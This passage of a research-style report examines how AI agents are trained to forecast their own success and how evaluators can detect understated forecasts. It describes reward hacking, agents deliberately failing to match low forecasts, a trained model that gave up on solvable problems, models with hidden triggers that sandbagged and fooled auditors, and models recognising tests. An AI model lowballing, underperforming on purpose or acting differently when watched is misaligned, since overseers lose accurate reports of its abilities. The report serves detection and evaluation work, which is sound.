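Other versions gave successes and failures equal total weight or replaced the middle part with a reward for forecasts that differed from the group's average. A control run rewarded only the format and the task result.

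Hathidara also trained agents offline, on recorded attempts by the untrained model. The agent read a recording up to some step, then chose an action and gave a forecast, but its action didn't affect the recorded attempt. It earned a reward of up to 0.5 for choosing the recorded action, 0.2 for the format and 0.3 for the accuracy of its forecast. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the text game TextWorld, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the simulated shop WebShop.

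In a separate WebShop comparison, six scoring formulas gave similar AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them was absolute error, which isn't proper and gives the best expected score to a forecast of 0% or 100%. The choice of formula may still matter for honesty, because AUROC doesn't measure whether a formula makes all the forecasts too low or too extreme.

### Lower forecasts that were more accurate

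The table shows the online results in ALFWorld. "Centred" versions include the term that favours 50%, and "spread" versions include the term that favours differences within the group.

| Training | Attempts solved | Average forecast, all steps | Calibration error, all steps | Average forecast, first three steps | Calibration error, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 47.5% | 0.42 | 47.7% | 0.28 |
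| Format and task result only | 18.8% | 47.4% | 0.43 | 47.6% | 0.29 |
| Centred | 19.4% | 16.1% | 0.12 | 18.9% | 0.05 |
| Centred, equal weights | 19.7% | 16.3% | 0.11 | 18.3% | 0.05 |
| Spread | 18.9% | 8.5% | 0.05 | 11.0% | 0.12 |
| Spread, equal weights | 20.3% | 8.2% | 0.05 | 10.0% | 0.13 |

All four accuracy rewards cut the calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no clear change in task success. The average forecast fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts was 5.7% before training and about the same afterwards. The untrained agent had overstated its chances by about 42 points and the trained agents still overstated them slightly, so the fall is not evidence of lowballing. None of the formulas rewards the agent for lowering its forecasts in general. The centred ones favour forecasts above the true probability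 when success is unlikely, which may explain why the agents trained with them still overstated their chances more than the others.

Much of the improvement came from the agents learning how rarely they succeed. An agent that always said 5.7% would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, compared with 0.250 before training.

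About 20% of the first three steps belonged to successful attempts, but the spread versions forecast only 10% or 11%. A user who asked one of these agents at the start whether to proceed would get roughly half the true figure. The labels probably caused this underconfidence, because long failed attempts supply most of the training steps. These agents' forecasts were only two or three points higher at the start, while the true rate was about 15 points higher. Perhaps the centred versions look accurate at the start only because their formula raised all their forecasts. Giving each attempt equal weight, regardless of length, would move the forecasts closer to what a user needs before starting.

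### Knowing which tasks will fail

The agents also got better at ranking their chances. For forecasts made in the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated two possible sources of this improvement, since an agent can rank steps well by knowing which tasks are hard or by recognizing when a particular attempt is going badly. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty. In that comparison, the untrained agent had an early AUROC of 0.61 and the trained agents had between 0.59 and 0.66, with no significant gain. The agents had learned to predict which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The comparison is imprecise because only 15 to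 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successes and failures.

Training mainly changed the agent's forecasts at the first step of a task. In a check with randomness switched off, the untrained agent gave itself exactly a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first forecasts distinguished easier tasks from harder ones. This helps with deciding whether to start a task, but less with deciding whether to abandon an attempt.

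In TextWorld, the trained agent's AUROC over the first three steps was only 0.51, close to chance, and the control run reached 0.52. Hathidara nevertheless reports an improvement in telling successful attempts from failed ones during those steps. Each online version also had only one training run, so some differences between versions may be luck.

### A margin between right and wrong answers

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions using tools and to state their confidence in each answer. They first compared two kinds of tool on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, looking only at questions it got wrong with and without tools. On a set of factual questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 88% without tools and 95% after training with a search engine. On a set of mathematics problems, it was 97% without tools and 89% after training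 with a code interpreter. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools differ in their effect because failed code produces an error message, while a search returns results whether or not they are relevant.

The *margin reward* is meant to improve confidence estimates without making wrong answers attractive. A correct answer with stated confidence *r* earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *r*)²], and a wrong one loses β₂*r*², where β₁ and β₂ can be any positive constants. A correct answer therefore always earns at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0.

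Whether this reward favours the true probability depends on the constants. If the agent is right with probability *p*, the slope of its average reward is zero when

*r* = β₁*p* / [β₁*p* + β₂(1 − *p*)].

An agent's best forecast equals its chance of success, *p*, for every *p* only if β₁ = β₂. If β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with an 80% chance does best by stating 67%, and one with a 50% chance by stating 33%. A developer who punishes confident errors more harshly would therefore teach the agent to understate its chances. If β₁ is twice β₂, the same two agents should state 89% and 67%.

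With equal constants, the margin reward equals (1 + β) for a correct answer minus β times the Brier loss. If β is one half, this is exactly 1.5 times another reward that Xuan and colleagues tested, which gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a third of the Brier loss. The table shows their results on one set of factual questions.

| Reward | Accuracy, 3B model | Calibration error, 3B | Accuracy, 7B model | Calibration error, 7B |
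|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 61.1% | 0.36 |
| Minus the full Brier loss | 22.3% | 0.09 | 65.2% | 0.22 |
| Minus a third of the Brier loss | 44.5% | 0.31 | 67.7% | 0.28 |
| Margin reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 69.3% | 0.24 |

Subtracting the full Brier loss gave the lowest calibration errors but halved the smaller model's accuracy. Xuan and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The margin reward did slightly better than the one-third version on both calibration and accuracy. Since the two can be the same reward, this advantage must come from the choice of constants or from chance. The margin gives accuracy of confidence less weight than accuracy of answers.

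### Separating the forecast from the work

Developers can avoid this trade-off by rewarding the forecast and the work separately. They can do this in several ways, but each leaves the agent some reason to distort the forecast or the work.

| Arrangement | What the agent can no longer gain by | What it may still gain by |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model makes the forecast | Lowering its own forecast | Holding back so that the other model expects less |
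| Separate rewards for forecast words and work words | Failing on purpose to make its forecast accurate | Lowballing, if the forecast's own reward favours low figures |
| The forecast is final before the attempt | Lowering the forecast after things go badly | Lowballing in advance, or working down to the forecast |

A separate model can make the forecast, either another language model or a small predictor that reads the agent's internal activity. One predictor in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* estimates the chance of success from the agent's average internal state at the moments when it chooses actions. Its calibration errors were between 0.02 and 0.07 on command-line, database and programming tasks. The agent doesn't state this forecast, so rewards for stated forecasts can't directly teach it to lower the figure.

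Such predictors can fail on unfamiliar types of task. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one on the internal activity of a 7B model as it read mathematics questions. Its calibration error was 0.12 on mathematics but 0.71 on programming. A second predictor, a language model that saw only the question, had an error of 0.24 on mathematics and 0.29 on programming. Both were trained on results from a fixed version of the model, so developers would need to retrain them as the agent improved.

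A separate forecaster also doesn't help if the agent earns a bonus for beating it. If the forecaster learns from the agent's results, the agent can make next month's forecast easier to beat by doing badly this month, as in the ratchet effect.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model with separate rewards for solving a problem and for then stating its confidence accurately. The reward for correctness updated the model only through the words of the solution, and the reward for accurate confidence updated it only through the confidence figure. This is called masking the gradient.

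Ma and colleagues give a reason for the separation. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its correct answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Reinforcing correct answers then also reinforces high confidence, while calibration requires lower confidence, so the two rewards conflict. By the same argument, both rewards would raise confidence in a model whose forecasts are too low.

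The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems for the model Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.44 |
| Correct answers only | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| Correct answers minus the Brier loss | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| The same rewards without separation | 57.3% | 0.26 |

The last two rows suggest that separation itself helped. A similar comparison by Li and colleagues found weaker support. Separate rewards cut their model's calibration error on programming from 0.23 to 0.15, but on mathematics, the subject it had trained on, the error rose from 0.09 to 0.12 and accuracy fell from 53% to 50%.

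Separation doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, because they also need a proper scoring rule. Ma and colleagues prove that honest forecasts score best under a strictly proper rule, but they train with absolute error, which isn't strictly proper. They set each forecast's target halfway between the group's success rate and the answer's own result. If 80% of a large group of answers are correct, the target is 90% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell whether its answer is correct does best by forecasting 90%, because that matches the target four times in five. If only 40% are correct, the targets are 70% and 20%, and the model does best by forecasting 20%, half its true chance. With squared error and the same targets, the best forecasts would be the honest ones, 80% and 40%.

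Li and colleagues had their model state its confidence before answering. They penalized the forecast by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the model's success rate across a group of attempts, and applied this penalty only to the forecast. For a 3B model, this cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.54 to 0.09. The forecast needed about ten tokens, compared with hundreds for methods that answer first, so a user could decide whether to go ahead before the model attempts the task.

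Stating the forecast first isn't enough on its own. In another run, Li and colleagues trained a model to answer correctly and then trained it further for accurate confidence alone, and it learned to give up. When asked for the missing coordinate of one of two parallel vectors, it put its chances of success at 0.3%, which was accurate because it didn't try to solve the problem. It said it needed more information, although the question contained everything necessary.

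Continuing to reward correct answers counters this, but the forecast and the work are still linked in two ways. The same network produces both, so training one can change the other. The model can also read its own forecast as it works, and a low figure might lead it to try less hard. Asking for the forecast in a separate session and keeping it out of the working session would remove the second link.

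A developer could combine these measures by using a proper scoring rule for a forecast made in a separate session and rewarding the attempt only for success. This would also ease the earlier problem of an outside stake. An accuracy penalty large enough to outweigh such a stake can make deliberate failure worthwhile, but if the penalty applies only to the forecast, the agent can't reduce it by changing its work. The stake would still lower the forecast slightly, and Li's and Ma's experiments used single answers, so the combination needs testing on agents doing long tasks.

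### Written norms of honesty

Developers also try to give models general values under which understating their chances of success would be wrong, whatever the reward. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the revision's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Another, care, includes doing work that people can rely on.

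Taken literally, these values rule out saying 50% when the agent believes its chance of success is 80%, which isn't truthful about its uncertainty, and failing on purpose to match the forecast, which isn't reliable work. They less clearly rule out lowering a forecast by five points and regarding this as caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

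Publishing a norm also doesn't prove that models follow it. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revision and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Seven months before the revision, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec.

Anthropic guides its models with a written set of principles called a constitution. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty as one of 15 dimensions on which the company checks whether the model follows the constitution. The summary also distinguishes deliberate underperformance from honest uncertainty.

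Understating an ability can seem harmless or even kind, which makes it harder to prevent with a general norm. Anthropic's post on sandbagging opens with a parent who tells a toddler there are no more raisins, when in fact the child isn't allowed any more. The author says this was "maybe" wrong. An agent that gives a low forecast to spare its user disappointment tells a similar lie, and the user may make a worse decision because of it.

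### When a reward pulls the other way

Some evidence suggests that models remain honest under pressure from a prompt. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs when pressed to lie. In Taylor and Bergen's game, described earlier, a reminder that lying is wrong made Claude Opus lie far less often, but Llama 3 70B only somewhat less. Neither test involved forecasts of success or training that rewarded dishonesty.

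Training is a harder test of an agent's honesty because it can change the agent's values. As described earlier, rewarding the outcome minus the forecast can reinforce low forecasts that the agent gives only occasionally. Honesty training beforehand might make those forecasts rarer, but they would increase the reward just as much, so later training would still push the agent toward them, though more slowly at first.

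Developers could keep rewarding honesty throughout training, for example by having a second model grade each answer against the written norms. Under the outcome-minus-forecast rule, the grader would have to deduct more than one point for each point of understatement. But a grader given only the words "I have a 50% chance" can't distinguish an agent whose actual estimate is 50% from one whose estimate is 80%. It would need the agent's record on similar tasks, and a developer who has that record can use it to score the forecast directly.

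## How can an evaluator detect a lowballed forecast?

An agent that makes its own low forecasts come true passes calibration checks. Suppose a coding agent can fix 80% of the bugs in a certain class but forecasts a 20% chance of fixing each one and deliberately fixes only 20%. Its average Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the same as if it had forecast 80% and done its best. If it knew which bugs it could fix, it could reduce its loss to zero by forecasting 100% for the ones it intended to fix and 0% for the rest.

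To catch an agent that lowballs its forecasts, an evaluator has to change something that wouldn't affect an honest agent and see whether the forecasts or the results change.

### Randomising the stakes

The evaluator can keep the tasks the same and randomly vary what the agent hears about how people will use its forecast. Each version of the announcement is an *arm* of the experiment. In a neutral arm, the evaluator says that the forecast is only for the record. In another arm, the evaluator says that the agent's rating will depend on how far its results exceed its forecast, so a low figure pays. A further arm could give the work to whichever agent forecasts highest. The test has four steps:

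1. Define success, choose the tasks and assign each one to an arm at random.
2. In a fresh session, make the announcement and ask for a forecast.
3. Have the agent attempt the task with the announcement and its forecast in view, and again in a session that contains neither.
4. Compare the average forecasts and success rates across the arms.

Step 3 needs both kinds of session because this test, unlike an ordinary calibration test, should reveal whether the agent reduces its effort to match its forecast.

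The announcement should concern only the forecast, because other incentives, such as a fine for failed fixes, could change an honest forecast too. The evaluator should also use several wordings of each announcement. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites experiments in which how a prompt offered models the option not to answer mattered more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

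Nobody appears to have published results from an experimental condition that rewards low forecasts. The table therefore uses three hypothetical agents, each able to solve 80% of the tasks, and shows what an evaluator should suspect in each case.

| Forecast, neutral arm | Forecast, low figure pays | Success, neutral arm | Success, low figure pays | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | Lowballing |
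| 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | Deliberate underperformance |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | Honest underconfidence |

The agent in the second row is perfectly calibrated in both arms, so an evaluator can detect the lowballing only by comparing them. Both figures can also fall without any intent to lowball. The announcement may distract the agent, or seeing a low forecast may lead it to give up early. If the agent succeeds more often in sessions without the announcement and the forecast, the evaluator knows that it could have done better, but can't tell whether it underperformed on purpose.

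The diagnosis in the third row is the least certain. An agent that has learned in training to say 60% whatever the stakes will produce the same figures even if its internal estimate is 80%. An agent that assumes people will judge it against its forecast, whatever the announcement says, will also produce them. An agent that forecasts 60% and deliberately solves only 60% in every arm doesn't appear in the table, because it looks like an honest agent of lower ability.

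### How many tasks the test needs

A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is that each arm needs about

16 × (σ/δ)²

tasks, where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts and δ is the shift the evaluator wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point shift takes 16 × 4² = 256 tasks per arm. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many.

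The evaluator can use fewer tasks by running each one in both arms, in separate sessions, and comparing its two forecasts. This removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. The number of tasks needed is then about 8 × (σ/δ)², where σ is now the standard deviation of the difference between the two forecasts. If σ is 12.5 points, 50 tasks are enough.

Changes in success are harder to detect than changes in forecasts, because each attempt gives only a success or a failure. At a success rate of 80%, the standard deviation of a single outcome is 40 percentage points. With 256 separate tasks per arm, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about ten points. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% with the same probability takes about 1,100 tasks per arm. An evaluator who runs 256 tasks per arm and finds lower forecasts but no drop in success may have missed a small amount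 of deliberate failure.

### Predicting the agent's success from outside

An evaluator can also compare the agent's forecast with one from a predictor that has nothing to gain from a low figure. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built such a predictor for coding agents. It gives each language model an ability score, gives another to the scaffold (the software that supplies the model with tools and instructions), and gives each task a difficulty score. The predicted chance of success is

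1 / (1 + *e*^−(model + scaffold − difficulty)).

For example, if the two ability scores add up to 1.39 more than the difficulty, the chance of success is 80%. The predictor learns the ability scores from past results. It can estimate a new task's difficulty from the problem statement, the code, the tests and a reference solution.

The predictor worked well on tasks and agents similar to those in its records. Its AUROC was 0.84 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. It reached 0.93 for new pairings of a known model with a known scaffold. On two benchmarks absent from its records, its best versions scored only 0.70 and 0.74. It can't make predictions for a model with no recorded results.

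The overall level of the predictions is also uncertain. Before a new pairing attempted any tasks, the predictor's estimate of its ability was off by 0.79 on average. An error of that size would turn a true chance of 80% into a prediction of 64% or 90%, so the predictions are too imprecise to reveal a forecast that is five points too low.

Other models' results can help predict how well a model will do. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar had 12 models predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test. In the capability test, models largely agreed on which subjects were hard. The other models' average results correlated at 0.83 with a model's own results, while the model's forecasts correlated at only 0.43, even though it had read the exact questions. Across the tests for which models had a record, an outside model that read the record predicted behaviour slightly better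 than the model itself did from the same record (0.28 against 0.19). In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a predictor trained on many models' records outperformed the stated confidence of much larger models.

Comparisons with peer agents show which tasks an agent should find hard, but an agent that is much better than its peers will beat their average on every task. The agent's own record is a more direct guide to its overall success rate, unless it has been failing on purpose. In that case, a predictor trained on the record will give an estimate that is too low, which will seem to confirm the lowballed forecast.

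In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, when a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, models reported a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". An evaluator could use this difference as a simpler check by asking for both kinds of forecast in every arm of the randomised test. If rewarding low figures lowers only the agent's forecast for itself, the agent probably hasn't changed its mind about how hard the task is. However, an agent that lowballs carefully could lower both forecasts.

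### Repeated attempts and deliberate failure

Repeating a task measures how often the agent succeeds under the test's conditions, which may be less often than it could. Failure is weaker evidence of what the agent can do than success, because an agent that fails to fix a bug ten times may not be trying. The evaluator should therefore vary the prompts and stakes to find the conditions in which the agent does best. The highest of several measured success rates will be partly luck, so the evaluator should test the agent again under those conditions on new tasks.

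Running an agent on each task many times can be expensive. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so 32 attempts at every task would cost about $11,000 to $16,000. More attempts also don't help if the agent underperforms in all of them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well evaluators can detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, training two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

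The auditors lost the game, classifying only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, when they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They suspected all three benign models and judged only one model fit for release, but it was underperforming. That model had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. In the second phase the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. They had done better in an earlier practice game with simpler models, catching one of the two underperformers and accusing no benign model.

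The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct solution to a task from the test. This restored full performance in both underperforming models, although the researchers confirmed the result for one of them only after the game because the auditors had run out of time to try it. But the training also raised some benign models' scores, in one case by ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so it is more reliable for removing deliberate underperformance than for detecting it. Training on a different kind of task helped with the model that underperformed broadly, but not with the one that underperformed only on hacking challenges.

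None of the models in the game predicted its own chances of success. A low forecast would probably have made the auditors' job harder, because it would have been consistent with the model being weak. The game doesn't show how often auditors would catch an agent that underperforms for its own reasons. The researchers trained the models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it where auditors could see. The two games together also had only ten models and one auditing team.

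The game's rules included a useful standard of proof. An underperforming model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on 100 questions with its trigger than without it, and the difference had to be significant in McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose result changed. A model would qualify if the trigger turned 15 failures into successes and five successes into failures (*p* = 0.04). It would not qualify if the trigger turned 20 failures into successes and ten successes into failures, because that ten-point gap could too easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.10).

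### Checking forecasts against choices

An agent's decisions may reveal a higher estimate than its forecast. Suppose the coding agent believes it has an 80% chance of fixing a bug but says 50%. The evaluator offers it a contract that pays $1 for success and charges $3 for failure. The agent should expect to lose $1 on average by its stated forecast, but gain 20 cents by its real estimate. If it keeps accepting such contracts, its stated forecast doesn't explain its choices.

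An agent may also accept a bad contract because it ignores the stakes, as the models tested by Wang and colleagues did when they kept answering despite heavy penalties. Comparing arms helps here too, because an agent that ignores the stakes will accept contracts at the same rate and give the same forecasts in every arm. If an agent's forecasts fall when low figures are rewarded but it accepts the same contracts as before, lowballing is the more likely explanation.

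*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) proposes a test that requires no assumption about what an agent values. If an agent's stated probability reflects everything it knows about an outcome, then also knowing the agent's choices shouldn't help anyone predict that outcome better. For example, suppose the coding agent forecasts a 50% chance of fixing each of 100 bugs, agrees to work on half of them and declines the rest. The evaluator then has it attempt them all. If it fixes 80% of the bugs it accepted and 20% of those it declined, it knew something that its forecasts left out. In medical diagnosis tasks, the paper found that models' stated probabilities left out information that their choices revealed, but the gaps were small for the strongest models.

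Passing this test doesn't prove that an agent is honest. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random and reports random probabilities would pass this part of the test. So would an agent that took 30 percentage points off every forecast, as long as none fell to zero, because its lowered forecasts would contain the same information as its real estimates. To catch a uniform understatement, an evaluator needs contracts with known payoffs, which imply a particular cutoff.

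A model's choices are a better guide to its beliefs when the model is stronger. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each case in three subjects, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of a model's answers, they inferred a single number for its apparent degree of belief, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance is 50%. Weaker models were much less consistent, so a mismatch between their forecasts and bets is weak evidence of lowballing.

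The size of a bet can also reveal confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on their answers, and about 99% of answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were correct. A lowballing agent could place small bets to match its low forecasts, but if winnings count towards its reward, the small bets would reduce that reward.

### Token probabilities and internal activity

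Evaluators can sometimes look for an estimate that the agent didn't choose to state. A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it writes one, so an evaluator can ask "Will you succeed?" and read off the probability of "Yes". In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), models rated their chances of coming up with a particular word before they tried. These ratings did not reliably predict success better than chance, but the probability of "Yes" did.

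The token probabilities a model gives its own answers depend heavily on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured these probabilities in five open models, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the text before them. The average was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the ranking of the answers also changed. A low forecast next to a high token probability could therefore be an effect of the prompt. The evaluator should use the same wording in every arm of the test and look at how the gap between the forecast and the token probability changes across arms.

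An evaluator with access to a model's internal activity can train a *probe*, a small predictor of success like those described earlier. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had small open models answer each question 50 times and trained probes to predict the share of correct answers. In one model, the probe's predictions correlated with the true shares at 0.80. The model's stated confidence corresponded to a pattern of activity almost unrelated to the one the probe used. Miao and Ungar could move another model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86% by strengthening or weakening its pattern for stated confidence.

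A reward for low forecasts could in principle change what a model says while leaving its information about success intact. To check, an evaluator could train a probe to predict success in the neutral arm, then apply it in the arm that rewards low forecasts. If the forecast falls from 80% to 60% between arms while the probe still predicts 80%, that is evidence of lowballing. A forecast well below the probe's prediction even in the neutral arm is evidence of trained lowballing that doesn't respond to announced rewards.

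A probe can mislead an evaluator if the agent failed on purpose in the results used for training, because the probe then learns to predict deliberate failure. The auditors' probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also flagged double negatives. A probe can also detect how hard the task is instead of anything specific to the model. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the average failure rate of five other models predicted a model's failures better than any probe of its own activity. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe's AUROC for correct answers was 0.59, no better than the 0.62 from token probabilities.

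### Is there a private estimate to find?

Some tests have looked for self-knowledge in models' choices instead of asking them about it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* describes a game in which a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate. A model with accurate self-knowledge would keep the questions it could answer. The researchers scored how closely each model's choices matched its earlier results on the same questions, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Most models scored above zero, but the best reached only 0.32, and some of that may have come from clues such as question length.

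In another game, the researchers told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model had to work out what it would have said. Even the best models changed their answers only about a quarter as often as they should have. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a later paper on the same games, concludes that these abilities are real but limited and depend on context.

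*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about its success that other models' activity lacks. Across all questions, probes of other models predicted a model's success about as well as probes of the model itself, largely because the models tended to get the same questions right. On questions where the models' results differed, probes of the model itself did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. This is probably because models remember different facts, while all of them can detect how hard a mathematics problem is.

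Other evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites two experiments. In one, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. In the other, models' judgements of grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which models seemed to report their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well.

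Even without private knowledge of its abilities, an agent can estimate its chances from the task's difficulty and its past results, and then report a lower figure. If agents forecast this way, an evaluator can make much the same estimate without asking them. The evaluator is at the greatest disadvantage when the agent knows something that isn't in the record, such as that it has been failing on purpose.

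### When the agent recognises the test

Models can often recognise tests, which would help an agent that lowballs only when nobody is checking. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The randomised test is especially easy to recognise, because ordinary users seldom explain how they will use a forecast. The agent sees only one arm in each session, but one such explanation may be enough for it to recognise the test.

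Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which reasoning about being tested made them less likely to take covert actions. Asking the agent afterwards whether it noticed the test doesn't show whether it recognised the test while working, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out.

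The best way to deal with an agent that may recognise tests is to run the test on real work. A company with many users could choose at random which jobs include a promise to rate the agent on beating its forecast, then keep that promise. Evaluators with access to the model's internals may also be able to suppress its recognition of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers did this to a model they had trained to behave differently when tested. The model then behaved as it did with real users. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model it was evaluating seemed to recognise the evaluation. An evaluator of forecasts should be equally willing to report no verdict when the agent seems to recognise the test.

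### What to publish

A published average can hide most of the problems described above. For others to check a self-forecast, the evaluator should publish:

- the exact question, the definition of success and the number of attempts allowed
- every announcement and how the evaluator assigned tasks to arms
- each forecast and result, including discarded runs, with the versions of the model and scaffold
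- what the agent could see during each attempt, including its forecast
- the data behind any outside predictor or probe, and the text that came before any token probability
- the smallest shift in forecasts and in success that the test could reliably detect

The evaluator should also state the main claims before seeing the final results. Blandfort and Pawar did this, choosing their methods on one part of the data and running the final analysis once on a part they had set aside. They released their code and measurements. They calculated how well a perfect predictor could have done given the noise in the results, so readers can tell a poor forecast from a noisy measurement.

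Full publication is risky because later models may train on the tasks or on descriptions of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned being tested. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the method and results straight away but giving some tasks only to a second evaluator, who can repeat the test on the next model.
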